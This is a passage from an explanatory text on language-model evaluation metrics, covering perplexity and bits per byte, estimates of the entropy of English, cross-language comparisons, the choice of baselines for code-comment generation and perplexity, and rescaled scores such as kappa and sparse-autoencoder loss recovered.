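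Bits per byte keeps the first two properties. It fairly measures how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text, and misleads only if a reader credits the whole result to the model. The figure is also slightly too high. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) explain in *Objective vs. Search* that a vocabulary often allows several ways to split the same string, and the usual test counts only the probability of the split that the tokenizer produced.

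### Context, test text and training data

Even with a fixed tokenizer, a model's perplexity can vary widely, partly because it depends on how much preceding text the model sees. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four models to measure the average code length per character on web pages. The code length kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

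The tester partly decides how much context a model has for each prediction. Testers often cut a long document into windows of, say, 1,024 tokens, so the first tokens in each window have almost nothing before them. If the windows overlap and the tester scores only the later part of each one, the same model gets a lower perplexity on the same document. The Gradient therefore recommends stating the context length with every result.

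Perplexity also depends on the text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 925 Reddit stories. The model averaged 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 12.9. They found lower perplexity for children's stories and higher perplexity for modern poetry, so a score of 12 could be poor for children's stories but good for modern poetry.

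How the text is prepared can also make it easier to predict. WikiText-103, a popular test set drawn from Wikipedia, replaces words that appear fewer than three times with a single "unknown" token, so a model scored on it never has to predict a rare name.

Overlap between the test text and the training data lowers a model's perplexity without making it better at predicting unfamiliar text. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 16 on unfamiliar text, or 4 bits per token. If it has memorised a tenth of the test tokens and predicts them with near certainty, its average falls to 3.6 bits and its perplexity to 12.1, even though it predicts the other nine tenths no better than before.

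One precaution is to test on text newer than the model. Scheibner and colleagues included BBC news articles partly because the articles are dated. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) used web pages collected in August 2026. Using newer text reduces overlap with the training data but can't rule it out, since new pages quote and copy old ones. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether the differences they found between genres came from the texts themselves or from how closely each genre resembled the training data.

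### The entropy of a text source

On average, a model's cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the source that produced the text. This entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol that remains even when the true probabilities are known. A reader who knew this lower limit could see how much the model could still improve.

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) defines the entropy of a language as the limit that the average information per letter approaches as the number of known preceding letters grows indefinitely. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.14 bits. Knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the preceding two to about 3.3.

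Nobody can tabulate the frequencies of all 100-letter sequences, so Shannon used a person's knowledge of English. He took 100 short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and had a subject guess each letter until they got it right, then move on to the next. In a further test with about 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

The number of guesses shows the order in which the subject ranked the letters, but not how confident the subject was. This is why the experiment gives a range. If $q_i$ is the share of letters found on the i-th guess, then for an ideal guesser the entropy F at that context length satisfies

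$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%. If every letter is an 80:20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If 60% of letters are certain and the other 40% are even choices between two letters, the entropy is only 0.4 bits. Both cases produce the same guess frequencies, and their entropies are the upper and lower bounds in the formula.

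Shannon's bounds with about 100 letters of context were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He acknowledged considerable sampling error, which is visible in the upper bound's rise from 1.7 bits for the 14th letter of a sample to 2.1 for the 15th, although extra context can't raise the true value.

Later work narrowed the range. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, cite a 1978 experiment by Cover and King in which people bet on the next letter of the same book. The bets showed how confident people were in each letter as well as how they ranked the letters, and gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, simulated the guessing game with models of known entropy to see where the true value tends to fall between the bounds. The simulations suggested that the entropy of English is 1.1 bits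 or less.

### Irreducible loss

A newer method extrapolates from the models themselves. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss (its average NLL) from its size and the amount of training data. A widely used one, from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, has the form

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five values to the results of many training runs. The last two terms shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow, leaving E, the irreducible loss. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeats the usual interpretation of E as the entropy of natural text.

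But E, the loss floor, comes from extending a curve far beyond the measured points, so a small error in the data can move it a lot. For example, three models, each ten times larger than the last, might have losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.68 bits per byte. The second gain (0.12) is 60% of the first (0.20). If each further gain is 60% of the one before, the remaining gains add up to 0.18, and the floor is 0.50. If the third loss had been 0.67, just 0.01 lower, the ratio would be 65% and the floor would be 0.43, a drop of 0.07.

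*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found a related problem in six Pythia models. Leaving E, the loss floor, out of the formula changed the fitted exponent by a factor of nearly two. This exponent describes how fast the loss falls with size. The paper adds that an accurate value of E is often unavailable until the whole curve has been fitted. E and the exponent are therefore estimated from the same points, so an error in one affects the other.

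Using the losses of 77 public models and 98 small character-level models on the August 2026 web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues worked with a loss floor of 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits) and a range from 0.260 to 0.334 nats (0.38 to 0.48 bits). A model at 0.60 bits per byte on those pages could therefore improve by between 0.12 and 0.22 bits per byte, a nearly twofold range.

| Estimate | Text | Method | Result |
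|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Biography, letters and spaces only | Human guesses | 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter |
| Cover and King | The same biography | Human bets | At most 1.25 bits per letter |
| Zhong and colleagues | Fiction from Reddit | Code length under one model | About 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from August 2026 | Extrapolation from many models | 0.38 to 0.48 bits per byte |

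(The range for Zhong and colleagues comes from dividing 2.56 nats by their rough figure of three to four characters per token.)

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Shannon's subject saw at most about 100 letters of context, whereas a language model can use thousands. His alphabet had 27 symbols, with no capitals or punctuation. A model's code length is only an upper bound on the entropy, because it includes the model's errors. Extrapolating to a floor is meant to remove those errors, but the result may be too high or too low.

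The texts differ too, so none of the figures can serve as a floor for another corpus. Entropy is a property of a source of text with particular probabilities, and "English" is not one such source. Zhong and colleagues note that early reviews already made this point. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) supports it with measurements on simple machine-written stories and Wikipedia articles. As training data increased, models of different designs converged on the same curve of loss against context length, which indicates that the curve is a property of the dataset. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats the floor as depending on both the data and the prediction task, and its fits give floors of 0.607 for text and 0.403 for a task that combines text and images.

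The floor may even be zero when context is unlimited. Shannon thought his results levelled off at around 100 letters, but Hilberg later argued that they fit a curve that keeps falling towards zero. Scheibner and colleagues say their own results are consistent with Hilberg's curve, although the decline is much slower than the early data implied. Their results for poems did seem to level off.

### Comparing models across languages

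Bits per byte deals with most of the tokenizer problem within one language, but it creates a new problem in comparisons between languages. Suppose a model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and another 100 to encode its translation, but the sentence takes 100 bytes to store and the translation takes 200. The model then scores 1.0 bit per byte in the first language and 0.5 in the second, although it predicted both versions equally well. Such differences in storage size are common because a Latin letter usually takes one byte in UTF-8, while a Khmer character typically takes three.

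*Apples to Apples?* tested how much this matters. It used 50 small single-language GPT-2 models, one for each combination of ten languages, from Arabic to Turkish, and five vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. The training texts were translations of each other, about 20 million words per language, so no language had richer content than another. The study then scored the models on parallel test sentences with six metrics and checked whether simple counts of tokens, bytes or characters could predict the results.

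| Metric | Count | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Average NLL per token | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Tokens | 0.89 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Total NLL per sentence | Tokens | −0.19 |
| Total NLL per sentence | Bytes | 0.14 |
| Total NLL per sentence | Characters | −0.38 |

Mean reciprocal rank is based on how high the correct token ranks among the model's predictions, and higher is better. For the first five metrics, a higher count of tokens, characters or bytes goes with a better score. Models with small vocabularies split text into more tokens, so they looked best on perplexity in every language. Chinese needs few characters and bytes, and it came last on both bits per character and bits per byte.

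The sixth metric, total NLL per sentence, isn't divided by anything. It compares languages on the same content, as the bits saved per sentence did in the translation study by Bugliarello and colleagues. None of its three correlations was statistically significant. For bytes and characters, this is weak evidence of no correlation, because with only ten languages a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test could therefore miss a moderate correlation with character count.

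A more striking result comes from the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English.

| GPT-2 on parallel sentences | Perplexity | Total NLL per sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 99.3 |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 277.7 |
| Arabic | 12.2 | 251.0 |
| Russian | 9.5 | 248.6 |

This English model has its lowest, and so best, perplexity on Russian and its highest on English. Yet on a test of grammar it chose the correct sentence 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, where guessing would give 50%. Dividing the total NLL by the average per token shows that the tokenizer split an average English sentence into about 25 tokens and its Russian translation into about 110. Each small Russian fragment is easier to guess than a whole English word, so the average NLL per token is lower in Russian even though the total for the sentence is two and a half times as high.

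The ranking of languages within a multilingual model also depends on the metric. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had almost no Russian in its training data, but Russian ranked first of four languages on perplexity. Chinese made up 18% of the data but ranked last on bits per byte. Only total negative log-likelihood (NLL) ranked the languages as their shares of the training data would suggest.

Total NLL works only for comparing texts with the same meaning. Otherwise it mainly measures length, since longer texts take more bits to encode. Even good translations vary, so the study compared English with two independent German translations of the same news text. English had a lower total NLL than both, and also than sets made up of the lower-NLL or the higher-NLL German version of each sentence. With perplexity, the choice of translation could reverse the order of the two languages. The rankings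 were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500.

The study left freer paraphrases out of this test and acknowledges that including them might have changed the result. It argues that paraphrases often differ in meaning. For example, "Can you play chess?" can mean "Is there a board in the house?", but "Do you know how to play chess?" cannot. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the method depend on how closely the translators followed the source.

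Many languages have no reliable parallel text, so total NLL can't be used for them. The method also assumes that the same content carries roughly equal amounts of information across languages, which linguists dispute. If one language requires its speakers to specify more, such as the gender of every noun, its sentences might take more bits even under a perfect model. *Apples to Apples?* accepts this and argues that a bias from the language itself is preferable to one from the tokenizer or the script.

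Total NLL also leaves the tokenizer's head start in place. On a single text, it equals bits per byte multiplied by a constant, so it ranks models in the same order, and untrained models with different tokenizers still get different scores. The total is also no more informative on its own than a perplexity. A total of 99.3 nats per English sentence depends on how long the sentences are, and it becomes informative only beside the same model's 248.6 nats for the same sentences in Russian.

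## What different baselines reveal

In *Neural Wikipedian*, Vougiouklis, Elsahar and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to write short biographies from database entries. They report a substantial improvement over their baselines in perplexity, BLEU and ROUGE, another measure of overlap with a reference text. How impressive this is depends on the baselines, since improving on random text is much easier than improving on the best rival system.

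A baseline is an alternative method that researchers score under the same conditions as the system they are testing. Most baselines are one of four kinds, and beating each kind supports a different claim.

| Baseline | Example for BLEU | Example for perplexity | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial method | Random or most frequent output | Equal probabilities, or word frequencies | The system has learned something about the task |
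| Cheap method | Copying the answer to the most similar known case | An n-gram model | The system's extra cost buys a better score |
| Best rival | The best published system | The best published model | The new method is an advance |
| Human performance | A second translator | A person guessing the next word | The system scores better than people on this test |

Some baselines have narrower uses. Researchers studying a model's internals may compare it with a copy that has one component's output set to zero (zero-ablation). *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) uses simple baselines to test metrics instead of systems.

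A system can score higher than every previously published system and still score lower than a simple method. This happened with programs that write code comments.

### Comments from random functions

A code comment is a short description, usually in English, that a programmer puts next to a function to explain what it does. By 2020 several research groups were treating comment writing as translation from a programming language into English and scored the results with BLEU. In *Code to Comment "Translation"*, Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) compared four families of datasets for this task with German–English news translation from WMT.

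To interpret BLEU scores for code comments, one study measured how similar programmers' own comments are to each other. From the 1,000 largest projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the researchers drew 5,000 random pairs of functions from different projects, 5,000 from the same project and 5,000 from the same class (a unit of code that groups related functions). For each pair, they scored one function's comment as if it were a system's output and used the other's as the reference.

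Pairs of comments from different projects averaged about 3 BLEU, and pairs from the same project scored a few points higher. Pairs from the same class averaged about 22, close to the best published results on some datasets, although the two comments describe different functions. A neural system that scores 22 might therefore do no better, on average, than a program that copies the comment of a random function in the same class.

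Gros and colleagues also compared comments that ought to match. They used 40 pairs of functions that an existing tool had identified as equivalents in different software libraries, and the comments in these pairs had an average BLEU score of about 32. This roughly estimates how closely two programmers agree when they describe the same job. It is weaker evidence than the score of 22 because the sample was small and its comments were much shorter than the others.

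Wrong comments can score well because comments are full of stock phrases, such as "returns true if" and "creates a new". If the reference is "returns true if the list is empty" and a system writes "returns true if the file is open", the output misstates what the function checks, but its n-gram precisions are 5/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4, which gives a BLEU score of 43.5. When Gros and colleagues replaced the most frequent 3-grams with random tokens, BLEU generally fell further for comments than for the English news text. A program that always prints the most common phrase would therefore be another useful trivial baseline for this task.

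Gros and colleagues warn against comparing the scores of 3, 22 and 32 directly with published ones, because they drew a new sample and filtered it differently. For example, they left out functions that only read or store a value. Without this filtering, the scores changed by one to three points. The same-class score also varied by 3.6 points between BLEU implementations, which is large compared with the gains papers were reporting. They advise recomputing such pairs for each new dataset.

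### Copying the nearest match

Gros and colleagues also tested a simple retrieval method. They loaded each dataset's training functions into Solr, a free search engine, with its default settings. For each test function, Solr found the most similar training function and returned that function's comment unchanged. It ranked matches with BM25, a standard formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.

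| Dataset | Retrieval | Best neural system compared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCom1 (Java) | 45.6 | 44.6 |
| DocString2 (Python) | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| DocString1 (Python) | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| FunCom2 (Java) | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| DeepCom2f (Java) | 32.7 | 38.2 |
| CodeNN (C#) | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| WMT news (German to English) | 2.2 | 42.7 |

The rows use different versions of BLEU, so scores are comparable only within a row. Even those comparisons are imperfect, because many of the neural scores come from earlier papers. The translation score of 42.7 is a 2019 system's result on the 2018 test set.

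The neural systems have similar BLEU scores on DeepCom1 (44.6) and WMT (42.7), but the retrieval scores are very different. On WMT, copying the nearest match from the training sentences scores almost nothing, so copying can't explain the neural system's translation score. On DeepCom1, copying alone is enough to reach the neural system's score, so that score isn't evidence that the Transformer did more than copy, though it may have.

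In random pairs from the code datasets, the similarity of two functions was almost unrelated to the similarity of their comments, with rank correlations of 0.15 or less. For German sentences and their English translations, the correlation was 0.02 across all pairs and 0.70 after Gros and colleagues dropped the roughly three quarters with practically no overlap. Retrieval can still do well on a code dataset with many near-copies, because it depends on the closest matches. Gros and colleagues suspected that a lack of near-copies explained the low score on CodeNN, whose code comes from Stack Overflow, a question site where users discourage repeated questions.

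The result also depends on how the dataset's makers divide it into training and test data. DeepCom2f comes with ten divisions, and the same retrieval method scored between 20.6 and 48.4 on them. If one paper tested its system on an easy division and another tested retrieval on a hard one, the scores could differ by more than 20 points even if the two methods were equally good.

### Later work on code comments

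Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, confirmed that copies raise the scores. They found that 20% of TL-CodeSum, a popular Java dataset, was exact duplicates. TL-CodeSum is probably the same data as DeepCom1 or very close to it, because both are described as having 69,708 functions from about 9,700 projects. Shi and colleagues removed the test functions that also occurred in the training data, which left 6,449 of 8,714. The Transformer that had narrowly lost to retrieval then averaged 28.4, down from 45.5, so it must have scored about 94 on the duplicates.

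Shi and colleagues also added duplicates back in different amounts. Every system's score rose, the ranking changed, and a system that combines retrieval with a neural network gained a lot. Shi and colleagues recommend a test without duplicates to measure how well a system handles new code. They also recommend tests with several levels of duplication to reflect real use, because programmers often copy code and a tool that finds an existing comment can be useful.

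Code from the same project has a similar effect. On another dataset, CodeSearchNet, the Transformer scored 25.2 when functions from one project could be in both the training and the test data, and 6.7 when each project was only in one. Commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, show a similar pattern. *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours* (2020) found that copying the message of the most similar earlier change worked better within a repository (a project's store of code) than across repositories.

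Retrieval and neural systems can have similar averages and still succeed on different functions. *Yet Another Combination of IR- and Neural-based Comment Generation* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier trained to decide, for each function, whether to copy the nearest match's comment or use a neural system. On FunCom, this scored 25.45, 41% above retrieval alone and 26% above the neural system alone, implying scores of about 18 and 20 for those two baselines. The gain came from avoiding bad matches. In one example, two functions named "setEnabled" differed by only a few tokens, but one comment was "set to true if component enabled" and the other was "set the value displayer active inactive".

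The strength of a retrieval baseline also depends on how it searches. In *Retrieval Augmented Code Generation and Summarization*, Parvez, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) used the CodeXGLUE test collection and removed the correct comment from the search database. BM25 scored 1.9 on Python and 1.8 on Java, against 19.3 and 18.5 for the best neural system without retrieval. However, they used code to search for comments, whereas Gros and colleagues used it to search for similar code. BM25 matches words, so it works poorly between code and English, which share few. A neural search model that Parvez and colleagues had trained to match code with comments scored 15.0 and 15.9, so the BM25 scores alone understate how well copying can work on this dataset.

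Large language models have since raised the scores a little. *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2024) reports 22.4 for Meta's Llama 2 on the Python part of CodeXGLUE, though with a different version of BLEU. Scores were generally higher where the reference comment shared more tokens with the code, and most of the shared tokens were in function names. A function called "remove_empty_lines" is likely to have a comment that begins "Remove empty lines". A program that prints the words in the function's name would be an even simpler baseline than retrieval, and it would show how much of the 22.4 requires reading the code.

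### Baselines for perplexity

Perplexity has two trivial baselines. The first is a model that gives every token the same probability, which is very easy to beat. The second predicts each word only from its frequency in the training data. Any model that beats the second on the same text must be using context, because those frequencies are the best that a model without context can learn from the training data.

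N-gram models are the usual baseline that needs little compute. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Wall Street Journal* test, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, had a perplexity of 109. A neural model with a lower perplexity on that text either uses earlier words or makes better use of the last two.

Even this comparison needs equal conditions. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) compares n-gram models that start afresh at every sentence with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information from one word to the next. On a small set of newspaper text called the Penn Treebank, the LSTM had a perplexity of 84 when it could use information from earlier sentences and 95 when it could not. The fair figure for comparing designs is 95, because the n-gram models had no access to earlier sentences either,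 though 84 is more relevant to someone who just wants the better predictor.

### People as next-token predictors

A human baseline for perplexity is hard to measure because nobody can state a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary like GPT-2's. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) first measured accuracy, which is easier. They asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text, showed them the right answer after each guess, and collected 18,530 guesses. The participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters beat every participant.

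Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar token boundaries may have hurt people more than lack of practice did. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably, though this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. An earlier study using a podcast transcript had a similar result, with 28% accuracy for 50 people combined and 36% for GPT-2.

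To estimate perplexity, Shlegeris and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 54 people. They showed each participant a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by the smallest GPT-2 model, and asked how likely each was to be right. These comparisons are enough to calculate the correct token's probability. Suppose the only possible tokens were the correct one, A and B, and someone considered the correct one twice as likely as A and four times as likely as B. The three probabilities must sum to 1, so the correct token's is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 57%. For a real vocabulary, the researchers had participants compare the correct token with a sample of tokens to which GPT-2 assigned high probability, then weighted the answers to represent the whole vocabulary.

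By this estimate, people's perplexity was higher than that of the smallest GPT-2, and the gap between people and models was much larger than half a bit per token. The exact figure is unreliable because the method assumes that all participants would assign the same probabilities, covers only 120 positions in the text, and penalises people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage. Some participants also found the scoring confusing. But using a small sample of tokens makes perplexity look lower than it is, which favours the human participants.

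An older and much lower figure for human perplexity, 12, still needs correcting. A 2020 presentation set it beside 20.5 for GPT-3, which made people look far better than the model. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 study in which participants rated how human some sentences seemed, without predicting any words. The researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexities of weak language models, then extrapolated it far beyond those models to the rating for human text. The human and GPT-3 figures also came from different test texts.

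Even small language models predict the next token better than people do, so human performance is not a ceiling for this task. Predicting better does not make a model a better writer, though. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 even though GPT-2 predicted better. Writing requires only one sensible continuation, but predicting well requires assigning good probabilities to all the plausible ones, including names and facts that few people know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the comparison may partly reflect how much general knowledge models store, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

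### Baselines that flatter

Researchers usually choose their own baselines, and a weak choice can make a new system look good even when every reported number is correct. They can spend months adjusting their own system but run the baseline with its default settings. They can give the baseline less data, a smaller network or less training, or choose one that is several years out of date. This doesn't have to be deliberate, because people adjust a system all the time while developing it and rarely do the same for the baseline.

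*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two newer designs that papers from 2016 had reported to be better: the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, which an automated search had produced. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of parameters and used the same automatic tuner to choose their hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate.

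| Design | Earlier perplexity on the Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. With only 10 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 59.6, better than the 62.4 reported in the original paper for a NAS model with 54 million. Another group's LSTM reached 57.3 at about the same time, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory's software.

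Settings that suit one dataset may not suit another. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia text larger than the Penn Treebank, an LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with settings chosen for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings chosen for WikiText-2. The Recurrent Highway Network, a newer design, had a perplexity of 75.6 when tuned for WikiText-2. A researcher who kept the LSTM's Penn Treebank settings would have found the newer design slightly ahead, although it was almost ten points behind the LSTM tuned for WikiText-2.

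This doesn't prove that the LSTM is the best of the three. On a third dataset the designs were nearly level, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up might favour LSTMs. They think it more likely that the Recurrent Highway Network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. Either way, the earlier comparisons are poor evidence that the newer designs were better.

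The name of a baseline reveals little about its strength, since "an LSTM" could be a weak model or a strong one. In *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018), an LSTM trained without regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) was at least as good as n-gram models but far behind the best neural models, several of which were LSTMs with better training. Size also makes a difference, and *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) reports perplexities from 54.1 for its smallest LSTM to 30.6 for a large two-layer version.

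A simple method can also look better than it is when the system it is compared with is weak. For commit messages, copying the nearest match scored 38.6 BLEU against 31.9 for a neural system, and 16.4 against 14.2 after researchers removed automatic and trivial messages. According to *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs* (2019), memorisation contributed most to the neural system's original score. But Pavel and Rebedea (2021), in *A Sketch-Based Neural Model for Generating Commit Messages from Diffs*, argue that this neural system was weak. They trained separate networks for different file types, and the combination beat copying on the original data but not on the cleaned data. It beat copying on both only after they added special treatment of Java code. The earlier result shows that one neural system wasn't worth using over copying, but it is little evidence about neural systems in general.

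The objection is a good reason to distrust a single baseline that a system's developers chose and ran themselves. It is a weaker argument against baselines in general, because researchers can make the choice harder to abuse by giving every system the same tuning budget, as Melis and colleagues did, and by reporting several kinds of baseline. Parvez and colleagues' full system, which feeds retrieved comments to a neural network, beat the network alone by 4.5 points on Java. Part of that gain could have come from access to a database of 1.1 million comments, so they also tested the same network with comments that BM25 had retrieved. The full system beat this second baseline by 3.2 points, which is the better estimate of what their search model adds.

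It helps to choose the rival system by a stated rule. Researchers might commit to using the system with the best published score on the test set at a given date, and rerun it with the same data and scoring program. The rerun is important because Shi and colleagues found papers on code comments that had copied rivals' scores from earlier work and compared them with their own, although the BLEU versions differed.

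Tuning models equally requires a lot of computation. Trying five values for each of six hyperparameters would take 15,625 training runs. Melis and colleagues' tuner needed about 1,500 for one such model, and they warn that similar care would take substantially more computation in machine translation, where the standard datasets are much larger. There is also no single definition of equal tuning, since giving each model the same number of runs favours a design with few settings over one with many. Melis and colleagues suggest that papers should say when a model works well only within a narrow range of settings, which would show readers how much its score depends on tuning.

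## Scores restated as a share of the distance between two reference points

A comparison with a baseline gives two numbers, and the reader still has to judge whether the difference between them is large. Researchers often combine the two by stating how far a score has moved from a floor towards a ceiling:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

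The result is 0 at the floor and 1 (or 100%) at the ceiling. The candidate in the first section who scored 40% on the four-option test has covered 15 of the 75 points between guessing and a perfect mark, or 20%. Someone who scores 60% on a true-or-false test, where guessing gives 50%, has also covered 20%. The formula also works when lower scores are better, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both negative.

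With both reference points fixed, rescaling can't change which of two systems is ahead or make a metric track quality better. It only adds a comparison with the two points, so an error in either point affects the result. For example, the best commercial system in the 2002 BLEU experiment scored 9.3. With zero as the floor, that is 36% of the way to the better human translator's score of 25.7, but 48% of the way to the other translator's 19.3.

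### Chance agreement and forecast skill

Chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, use the same formula, with the agreement expected from chance as the floor. Suppose two people label translations as acceptable or not, and agree on 91% of them. If each accepts 90% of the translations, labelling at random at those rates would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% agreement. Kappa is then (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.50. If each person accepted only half of the translations, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 91% would give a kappa of 0.82. Kappa may therefore differ between two datasets because the share of good translations differs, not because people labelled one more carefully.

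Weather forecasters use skill scores, which are usually calculated from an error measure such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). A perfect forecast has an error of zero, so the formula simplifies to 1 − error/(floor's error). In a town where it rains on 20% of days, forecasting a 20% chance every day gives a Brier score of 0.16. With that constant forecast as the floor, a forecaster who scores 0.12 has a skill of 25%. In a town where it rains on half of all days, the constant forecast scores 0.25, so a score of 0.12 gives a skill of 52%.

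### Loss recovered

Researchers use the formula to judge sparse autoencoders, which are tools for studying what happens inside a language model. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the list into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the list from them. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept. One feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4 responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

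The rebuilt activations are never exact, so researchers test how much the errors matter to the model. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the test as three runs over the same text:

1. The model runs unchanged, and the researchers record its loss.
2. It runs again with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activations at one layer. The later layers carry on from the reconstruction.
3. It runs a third time with zeros in place of those activations.

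$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder that always outputs zeros would score 0% and a perfect one 100%.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 nats and the substitute raises it to 2.2. The share recovered depends on the floor.

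| Possible floor | Loss at the floor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model with one layer's activity zeroed | 12 | 98% |
| A model that knows only word frequencies | 7 | 96% |
| A smaller trained model | 2.6 | 67% |

A loss of 12 is worse than uniform guessing, since a model that gave each of 100,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 11.5. If a loss of 12 counts as 0% recovered, a substitute that raised the model's loss from 2.0 to 3.0 would still recover 90%, although perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 20.

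Loss recovered is the same in nats and bits, because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every loss by the same constant. Perplexity isn't proportional to loss, so using it in the formula changes the result, and the 67% in the last row would become 73%.

### GPT-4 at 98.2% and at 10%

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the difference in loss between zeroing the activations and leaving them unchanged. Yet the resulting loss matched that of a language model trained with only 10% as much computation as GPT-4.

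Gao and colleagues give the 98.2% only in a footnote, because they think the floor makes poor reconstructions look good. Their autoencoder works on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Zeroing it five sixths of the way through the network erases almost everything the model has computed about the text. Zeroing the output of a single component does less damage, because the rest of the running total remains. Shares recovered at different places in a model therefore have different floors and aren't directly comparable.

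To convert a loss into compute, researchers need a series of models that share a design and a training method but differ in compute. They measure each model's loss on the same text, fit a curve, and find the compute at which the curve reaches the altered model's loss. A common form for the curve is

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

where C is the compute, E is the irreducible loss, and a and b come from the fit. The altered model then matches this share of the original's compute:

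$$\frac{C_{\text{substitute}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}} - E}{L_{\text{substitute}} - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

Suppose E is 1.0 and b is 0.08. The original model's loss is then 1.0 above E and the altered model's is 1.2 above it, and (1.0/1.2)^12.5 is about 0.10. These invented values show how a single rise in loss can produce figures close to both of those for GPT-4.

| Loss with the substitute | Share recovered, floor of 12 | Equivalent share of compute |
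|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 96% | 1.5% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 10% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 30% |
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 88% |

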